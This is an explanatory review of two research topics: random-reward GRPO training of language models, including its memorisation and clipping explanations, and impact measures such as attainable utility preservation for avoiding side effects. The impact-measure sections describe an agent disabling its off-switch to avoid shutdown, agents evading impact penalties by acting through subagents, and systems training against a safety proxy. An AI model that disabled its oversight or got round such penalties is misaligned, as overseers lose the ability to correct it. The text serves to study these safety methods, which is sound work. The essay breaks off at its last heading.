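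A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. To make a model better at mathematics, researchers often use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
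3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

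With random rewards, a coin toss replaces the checking program in deciding whether each answer gets a one or a zero. Swapping all the ones and zeros in a group reverses every advantage, and the swapped rewards are just as likely as the originals. The average push on the weights is therefore zero for any given set of answers. Each individual push still moves the weights, so they drift.

Mao and colleagues point out that such a drift can change a model's average behaviour. Suppose a model uses some method on 12% of questions (log-odds of −2). If training is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 1, the model ends up using the method on either 27% or 5% of questions, or 16% on average. By the same arithmetic, the use of a method falls from 88% of questions to 84% on average, so drift alone doesn't favour good methods.

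A random reward differs from a correct reward with some random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward programs, theory predicts that random errors multiply the speed of learning by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, J was 0 and the model did not learn. Rewards assigned by coin toss also have a J of 0, so the theory predicts that they produce only drift.

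### Large gains for one family of models

In *Spurious Rewards*, by contrast, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by training it with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer, and by 13.8 points when they rewarded any answer that put something in a box.

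The results were similar whether the chance of a reward was 0.1%, 30% or 70%, though the speed of improvement varied. With no rewards at all, nothing changed. But when Shao and colleagues trained models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, spurious rewards usually helped little or made them worse.

A habit of writing code might explain the difference. Before training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After the training, more than 90% of answers contained code. Prompts that encouraged code also raised the model's accuracy.

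This habit can explain only part of the gain. At those two accuracies, using code in 65% of answers gives an overall score of 49.4%. Using it in every answer would raise the score to 60.9%, an improvement of 11.5 points, or about half of what random rewards achieved. The rest must come from greater accuracy within each kind of answer, unless the model switched to code mainly on problems where code is unusually helpful.

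### Does the update rule favour old habits?

GRPO uses a technique called clipping to limit how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the answer. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the algorithm stops pushing a probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

Inside these limits, random rewards push a token's probability up as much as down on average. Once the probability crosses a limit, only pushes back towards the range remain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain how this can favour likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can cross either. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so it can cross only the lower limit, where the remaining pushes are upward.

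In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to this bias because it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, several times with clipping and several times without. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Mao and colleagues also ran 55 experiments in which no token crossed the clipping limits, and one of the models trained on random rewards still gained 69.5 points on arithmetic problems.

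Chen and colleagues add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that ordinary updates were at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the one from the runs without clipping, because ordinary updates under random rewards average to zero, while a much smaller correction in a constant direction could still matter over many steps.

Clipping made the models' answers more predictable and training without it made them more varied, but accuracy could rise in both cases. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, the accuracy of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply from around step 150. These results suggest that the gains don't require clipping.

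### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had learned MATH-500 from the web pages in its training data. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Neither model could complete any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

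They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

A result from Shao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

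*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. Mao and colleagues report experiments that alter individual neurons or transfer internal signals between runs. The results suggest that the middle layers retrieve a memorised answer and the later layers adapt to it. The model also improved on LiveMathBench, though by less, and the paper tentatively attributes those gains to better formatting or unused ability.

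Some of the gain on MATH-500 may only make up for a prompt format that lowered the original score. Qwen's base models score much lower when questions are in the chat format used for assistants. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without that format before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of research on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, since changing the prompt requires no training.

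Memorisation is a convincing explanation for much of the improvement on MATH-500. The fresh problems are a less conclusive test of whether it explains all of it, because they require long calculations with decimals, and a model could have unused skills that help with word problems but not with such calculations.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it writes fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. Their measure of the expected damage is

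c(G − c) / G

For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 0.94 when 15 are correct.

The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. The expected damage equals the total advantage that a correct reward would have given to the correct answers. Random rewards give them none of this advantage on average, and the total is smaller for a strong model. The formula also gives 0.94 when only one answer is correct, so the expected damage to a very weak model should be just as small.

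The experiments further support the idea. The Llama model that had learned from a stronger model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Shao and colleagues did see gains in the smaller model, but they came later. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, while two stronger models made steady early gains.

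The smaller Qwen model did not improve, which suggests that having seen the test is not enough for random rewards to help. The Llama model's improvement is less clear evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues describe the Llama family as uncontaminated in one passage but write in another that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

### How far can a model get without being told what is right?

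Mao and colleagues avoid the problem of leaked tests by generating their own arithmetic word problems. They ask how much a model could improve from its current state, which they call its reachability. If θ₀ is the starting model, B is the training budget and J is the score on a task, then

Reach(θ₀, B) = the highest E[J(A(θ₀, B))] over all allowed training procedures A

The expectation averages over the randomness in training. If the allowed procedures are those that never use correct answers, the average score after training on random rewards is a lower bound on reachability.

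This idea was applied to saved versions, or checkpoints, of the language model OLMo-2. Each run lasted 500 updates, with four answers per question. An early checkpoint gained about half a point on average with either correct or random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of the main training phase gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random rewards.

The next phase, called mid-training, used more carefully selected text, including worked arithmetic problems in a similar style. Random rewards gave their largest average gain, 26.8 points, shortly after this phase began, but the gain did not last. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change was as low as −11.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

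### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

The experiment with stored answers described earlier compared the last checkpoint before mid-training with one from shortly after it began. Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write one set of answers and train on both sets, with 16 runs for every combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
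|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The 80% run is an outlier, since the median run in the same row ended at 11.5%, slightly below where it started. When both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's answers, the later checkpoint's advantage in average gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 14.8 points. When both trained on the later one's answers, the interval is 3.3 to 19.0 points. Only one of the six statistical tests planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, when both trained on the earlier one's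 answers.

Both checkpoints trained on the same wrong answers, so the experiment separates the effect of the learner from the effect of answer quality. The account by Chen and colleagues does not separate these effects.

The scoring method complicates the comparison because some models answer a question correctly, then invent and answer another, and the scoring program may pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Training raised the later checkpoint to about 39% on average and lowered the earlier one to between 21% and 29%. The later checkpoint still gained more, but it ended roughly where the earlier one had started.

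### Training on random words

Mao and colleagues also changed the questions while keeping the rewards random. They used the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, and always tested it on real arithmetic problems. Four of the five kinds of prompt included an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line.

| Training prompts | Runs | Average final accuracy | Best final accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
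|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated quiz questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on gibberish instead of real questions could still make a large gain, reaching 68.5% accuracy, but only if the prompt told it to do mathematics. On average, runs with this instruction ended slightly below the starting accuracy. The instruction led to larger changes in accuracy, which exceeded 10 points in half of the runs with it and in none of the runs without it.

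The two kinds of random prompt also differed in other ways. For example, those without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer". The comparison therefore supports the idea that cues about the task matter, but doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

Two other models gave mixed results. With the instruction and random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.3% to 50.8% on average and reached 91.5% in its best run. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to 16.6% on average, although one run reached 64%.

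A model could score well without following the instruction. The model that scored 86.5% after training on quiz questions never put its answer on a marked line, so it would have scored zero under a strict reading of the task. These runs partly change how a model presents its answers, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be shallow.

### Does picking the best run give the answer away?

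Random rewards give each training run no information about which answers are correct. Picking the most accurate run brings that information back, because it requires checking the finished models against the correct answers.

Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits about what counts as correct, which is 3 bits for 8 runs and 5 bits for 32. This doesn't limit the gain in accuracy, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. In the experiment with random tokens and the maths instruction, choosing the best run conveyed at most five bits but raised the score from an average of 17.5% to 68.5%. Mao and colleagues had also chosen the learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs, which gave correct answers another way to influence the results.

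The definition of reachability uses average gains, which avoid the bias of selecting only the best results. On average, random rewards on ordinary arithmetic problems made the last mid-training checkpoint about 6.5 points worse. The best runs are still useful evidence, because with only 200 test questions, luck in scoring could move a result by a few points but not from 20.5% to 68.5%. These runs show that a short period of training can be enough to reach a much better model, although training with random rewards rarely produces one and often undoes the improvement. One model trained on quiz questions reached 86.0% after 300 updates but ended at 22.5%.

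### What carries the information?

Of the three possible carriers, the learner's prior knowledge matters most here. The coin tosses contain no information about mathematics. The model also has no environment to discover as it would in a maze, because writing a token only adds it to the text. Vision networks trained on random labels picked up some information from photographs that were new to them, whereas these language models train mostly on text they wrote themselves.

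The prompt draws out a particular kind of behaviour, but random tokens and a general instruction cannot teach a model arithmetic. The model must have learned it earlier, and OLMo-2 began to respond strongly to random rewards only after its training data included more arithmetic problems.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which prior knowledge matters. Memorised solutions probably explain a large part of Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500, along with its habit of writing code. Memorised answers are much less likely to explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems, where familiar methods and answer formats seem more important. A large gain from random rewards is therefore evidence that a model already had useful knowledge, but we need further tests to tell whether that was a skill, a stored answer or a better way of formatting its output.

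## Does preserving the ability to reach random goals prevent side effects?

In small simulated worlds, an agent that preserves its ability to reach random goals avoids several kinds of side effect. In a larger simulation, agents trained this way caused 28% to 75% as many side effects as ordinary agents, but their auxiliary goal came from a network trained on that simulation. The method also measures only what the agent could do, so it can miss harm to people or distant places.

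### The price of a push and a step

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) starts with a set of auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for Rᵢ. The penalty adds up how far these totals differ from the totals for doing nothing (∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

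The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ determines how much the penalty counts. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues use the sum of the totals for doing nothing as the scale. Without it, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times larger, even though the goals would be the same.

An invented world with three states illustrates this. In A the agent stands to the left of a crate, in B it stands to the right, and in C the crate is stuck in a corner. From A or B, the agent can stay where it is, step to the other side, or push the crate into the corner, but it can never leave C. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a single random reward function gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 per step in A, B and C. The best plan for this reward is to stay in A.

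| Action in A | Best total for the random reward | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Step to B | 5.82 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Push the crate | 3.30 | 2.70 | 0.45 |

The step gets a small penalty because the agent can step back. Averaged over rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the unscaled penalty is 0.30 for the step and 2.26 for the push. If γ rises to 0.99, the step's penalty rises only slightly, to 0.33, but the push's rises to 24.8.

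Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on how much a reversible change can alter optimal value. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. When k is 1, the limit is 1 for any discount factor γ. For an irreversible change, the difference can approach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

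One random reward is not always enough to detect the push. In a third of draws, C has the highest reward, so pushing the crate only gets the agent there a step sooner.

### What should the agent's abilities be compared with?

AUP compares acting now with doing nothing now, a baseline that Turner and colleagues call stepwise inaction. They rejected two simpler choices. If the agent compares its abilities with those it had at the start, it is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty.

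The stepwise baseline has its own problem, because doing nothing can be dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of a self-driving car that will crash if it does nothing as it enters a bend. Turner replies in the post *Attainable Utility Preservation* that the comparison then needs a more suitable default than literal inaction. But someone has to choose that default, and random rewards can't help with the choice.

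The penalty also applies when an agent becomes more able to reach goals, because people must remain able to correct the agent. If the agent is about to be shut down, disabling its off-switch improves its prospects for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Relative reachability, an earlier method, does count only losses. It averages them over every state x:

Σₓ max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(current, x), 0) / number of states

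Here reach is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get to x, or 0 if there is no route. In the crate example, with staying in A as the baseline, stepping to B slightly reduces access to A, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Pushing the crate removes all access to A and B, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63.

Naiff and Goel point out that the reachability of a state x is the optimal value for a reward of 1 on arriving at x. Relative reachability and AUP therefore both penalize changes in optimal value. Relative reachability uses one goal for each state and ignores gains, while AUP uses a chosen or random set of rewards and counts both gains and losses.

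### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds:

- **Options:** the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, which it should leave alone.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and should not put it back.
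- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state an independent number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the values of these rewards over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each, moving at random in the first 4,000. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. One version, "model-free AUP", compared actions only one step ahead. The full version used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead, and the other variants each changed one part of the full version.

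| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
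| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every agent failed the off-switch test except full AUP and the version with the never-acted baseline. Relative reachability and losses-only AUP failed because staying switched on doesn't reduce any ability.

Model-free AUP failed for a different reason. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is the best plan for most auxiliary rewards. Waiting therefore scores almost the same as disabling the switch immediately. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while switched on, the difference is only 1, whereas the difference between staying on and being shut down would be 250. Full AUP avoids this by simulating the agent doing nothing for several steps after its first action. By the end, an agent that disabled the switch is still running, while one that waited has been shut down. The starting-state version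 failed for much the same reason as model-free AUP, since the agent can still disable the switch at the start.

The weight on the penalty, λ, also matters. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing is 1. The agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. Designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low.

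Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. By their account, AUP did better because of those design choices, not its random rewards. The random rewards matter because they replace a complete list of states, and five rewards were enough in Options.

### A larger world

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have looked without the agent.

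SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent couldn't realistically learn the values of a reward that assigned each one an unrelated number. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward differently:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, learned to summarise each observation as a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward.
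3. The agent spent a million steps learning the values of that reward.
4. It then trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

This reward contains information about what SafeLife looks like, so it is not a strictly random objective, although nobody chose it to protect green cells. A second version of AUP instead used a random projection, which is a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image of the game. The comparison agent used PPO, the algorithm described earlier, with no penalty.

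| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO's | AUP's task reward | Version with a random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | As many side effects as DQN, which had no penalty |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | No better than PPO |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Slightly worse than AUP |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% of PPO's side effects, with the same reward as AUP |

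Turner and colleagues conclude that the random projection reduced side effects only slightly on the first three tasks, although it cut them by 48% on the last. They suggest that the encoder gives the reward more structure than a random projection does. But they list λ as 0.001 for the random projection, a hundredth of its final value for the encoder. The two rewards may also have had different scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

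Penalizing every cell that differs from its starting state is much simpler than AUP, and it caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks. Little moves by itself in the first three tasks, so this penalty is nearly the same as the side-effect score. On the last task, where cells appear at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage over simple comparisons is therefore clearest when the environment changes on its own.

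The results also varied between sets of levels. In a separate series of runs on the easy task, AUP's side effects with its usual settings were just over half of PPO's, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. They tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even AUP's worst settings did better than PPO.

### Are the values of different goals correlated?

Turner and colleagues think one auxiliary reward can be enough because optimal values are correlated across rewards, as in their example of spilled paint in a factory. In the gridworld study, they argued that without such a correlation, finding a reward that discouraged the side effect would take an enormous number of random draws. The crate example suggests a less ambitious explanation, that a few random rewards are enough to detect the loss of a large share of the states in a small world. Pushing the crate closes off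 two of the three states, and two thirds of random rewards are highest in one of those two. The chance that five random rewards are all highest in the remaining state is (1/3)⁵, or one in 243.

By the same reasoning, small losses in a large world should be hard to detect. Suppose an action closes off one in every 1,000 states, and the rest are equally accessible. The chance that at least one of 30 independent rewards is highest in a lost state is only 3%. *Attainable Utility Preservation* treats AUP's success in SafeLife with a single reward as strong evidence against this possibility.

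That conclusion is too strong, because the SafeLife reward didn't assign independent numbers to states. An encoder gives related numbers to related images, as does a random projection, because it adds up pixels. A disturbance that spreads across many cells can therefore change the reward in many later states at once. The experiment shows that AUP can work without sampling a separate goal for every state that might be lost, but not that independent random goals would work in a world of that size.

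If each auxiliary reward is a noisy measure of the same loss, using more of them should give a more reliable estimate. In SafeLife, however, AUP did poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The extra rewards may have been copies of the first, because the encoder produced only one number and, as the method is described, every auxiliary reward equals that number. The agent would still have learned the values of each copy separately. Encoders that produced more numbers usually led to more side effects, possibly because their rewards were harder to learn.

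The penalty gets its information from what the agent can do later, as setting the discount factor γ to 0 shows. A reader asked what this would do to the auxiliary rewards in a discussion of TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a forum post about the SafeLife study. Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) replied that the penalty would vanish, because these rewards depend only on the current state. It would also vanish in the crate example, where all three actions would have a total of 0.6.

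AUP also relies on the true goal resembling the random ones. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a game that makes this assumption explicit. At each step there is a probability p that a person reveals the true reward, which the agent then pursues. Until that happens, the agent's best policy maximises

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

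with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages are over the rewards that might turn out to be the true one. An agent that expects to be corrected soon should therefore care more about keeping its options open. But independent random numbers are a poor substitute for these possible rewards if people's goals depend on details that such numbers rarely pick out.

The game also gives the agent credit for gaining abilities, whereas AUP penalises gains. The game assumes that the person can always reveal the true reward, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sharing a world with people might use its abilities to prevent correction. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to address that case.

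### When preserving options means interfering

An agent rewarded for keeping goals achievable may stop other people from using things up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) studies this with an agent that earns extra reward for being able to complete a future task. The task is to reach a goal state chosen uniformly at random from all states.

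In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi makes every future task involving it impossible, so the agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the current task.

Their solution adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the default, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. The real agent earns credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, and nothing happens at random, the credit is γ raised to the larger number. The real agent therefore gains nothing by being able to reach a goal faster than the imaginary one, or by saving a dish that the person would have eaten anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in deterministic worlds, following the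 default then earns at least as much extra reward as any other policy. In such worlds, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

With exact values and ten sampled tasks at a time, the agent without a default interfered with the sushi in every episode, while the agent with a default never did. Both agents avoided breaking a vase and pushing a box into a corner. An agent rewarded only for the ability to return to its starting state still pushed the box into the corner, because every route to the goal made returning impossible.

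Estimating the values with a neural network made the method less reliable. The agent with a default interfered about once in 20 episodes. On the hardest level, with three boxes, it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

Randomness is harder to handle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere when that happens, but it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. To do both, it would have to know in advance whether the person will knock over the vase, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

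They also disagree with Turner and colleagues about the baseline. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing more, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Looking further ahead increases the penalty for opening the door, but the agent receives that penalty whether or not it closes the door.

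Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the world with one in which the agent had never acted. This brings back the problem of the rescued vase, which they would solve by changing the task reward so the agent earns it only while the vase is intact. They think it is reasonable to ask designers to specify which effects are part of the task, since this is easier than listing everything the agent shouldn't do.

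### Harm outside the agent's own abilities

The auxiliary values may hardly change when the harm is far away, as in Turner's example in the forum discussion of a robot that has a large effect on something a mile away. In a 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for AI systems below human level that work for one person. He made an exception for systems that don't physically interact with nearby objects, because their effects may not change what they themselves can do.

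Another reader objected that preserving the agent's options doesn't necessarily preserve anyone else's. Turner agreed and replied that people's options would be safe if the agent also let them use its abilities freely. This makes AUP depend on the agent being willing to accept control, which the penalty does not guarantee.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the difference can matter. Two agents each need the same key to build a box, and each loses a point for every step it takes. When the first agent cared only about its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. When the first agent gave even a little weight to the second's reward, it returned the key, which lowered its own score to −25 and raised the second agent's to −33. The experiment did not include AUP, but AUP's penalty on changes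 to the first agent's own abilities would give it no direct reason to return the key.

The remedy requires information about other agents' rewards or values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting it from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they don't test these methods. Differences in the scale of people's rewards also make it hard to decide how much weight to give each person.

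The penalty may also fail if the agent can act through another agent. Stuart Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can evade a penalty on its own future options by restricting those options while another agent acts for it. According to Naiff and Goel, this can defeat limits on gaining abilities but not limits on losing them. They add that an assistant under the agent's full control doesn't help it evade the penalty, because the assistant's abilities then count as the agent's own. They describe the remaining restrictions as loose.

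This result is awkward for AUP because its penalty on gains enabled it to pass the off-switch test. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it is less vulnerable to this kind of evasion, but it failed that test.

### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

Impact measures have not become a general method for controlling advanced AI. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) finds that they apply mainly to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. They usually require the agent to observe the full state of the world, and little research covers cases where it can't. SafeLife is a much harder test than the early gridworlds, but it is still a simulated grid with a built-in action for doing nothing.

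Recent papers keep some parts of AUP and replace others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, an approach that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the random rewards with scores from overseers, such as smaller models or programs that check for particular risks.

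*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns AI that cares for a person, notes that both AUP and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. Its method instead limits harm to the person first, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

In the 2020 forum post, Turner was also pessimistic about using impact penalties directly on artificial general intelligence. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

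## What can a safety method built on uninformed proxies detect, and what does it miss?

An uninformed proxy can detect both large changes to an environment and inputs unlike the ones it was built from. It misses harms that are small by those measures, even if they matter a lot to people, and it becomes less reliable when a system trains against it.

The case for using such a proxy as a safeguard rests on three premises:

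1. Random objectives register changes in environment structure.
2. Serious harms change environment structure.
3. A random objective goes on registering these changes when a system trains against it.

If all three are true, a random objective will register serious harms without anyone having to list them.

Random objectives reflect some kinds of structure more than others. The values of random rewards respond most to differences that last for many steps, and the error in imitating a random network depends on the networks' kernels. If an action closes off one state in a thousand, 30 independent rewards will usually miss it. A safety method built on random objectives can therefore reliably detect a serious harm only if the harm changes the structure a lot, and in ways that the chosen objective responds to.

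### Harms that barely change the structure

Suppose that in the earlier two-room example the only harmful change is a move from A1 to A2. For random rewards with variance 1, the expected squared difference in value is 2 for that move and 28.7 for a change of room. A threshold low enough to flag the harmful move will nearly always flag the harmless change of room too.

Adding more random rewards makes this worse. With a single Gaussian reward, the harmful move produces the larger difference about 16% of the time, by chance. With 30 rewards this almost never happens, because the averages settle near 2 and 28.7. The two signals would be equal only if the rewards had about 19 times as much variance in the contrast between A1 and A2. Someone would have to know that this contrast matters to choose such rewards, so the proxy would no longer be uninformed.

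A household robot tidying a cabinet might swap the labels on a heart drug and a bottle of vitamins. It can still go everywhere it could before, and it can switch the labels back. If swapping them and switching them back each take four steps and γ is 0.99, the earlier bound for reversible changes limits the difference in optimal value to 3.9 for any reward between 0 and 1, compared with up to almost 100 for an irreversible change. The same limit applies if the robot takes four steps to turn the bottles to face the wall.

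Swapping the drug labels is dangerous because a person will rely on them. The robot can undo the swap until the next dose, so its own abilities hardly change. Once the labels are swapped, the person will take the wrong drug if the robot does nothing, so a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing gives the robot no reason to step in. A proxy that looked ahead as far as the next dose might detect the poisoning, but only if the robot's model of the world included the person's health and the random rewards depended on it. The model's designer decides whether to include the person's health, and that decision requires some idea of what matters.

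Large changes can also be harmless. Demolishing a condemned building closes off many more states than swapping two labels does, and it may hurt nobody.

### Training against the proxy

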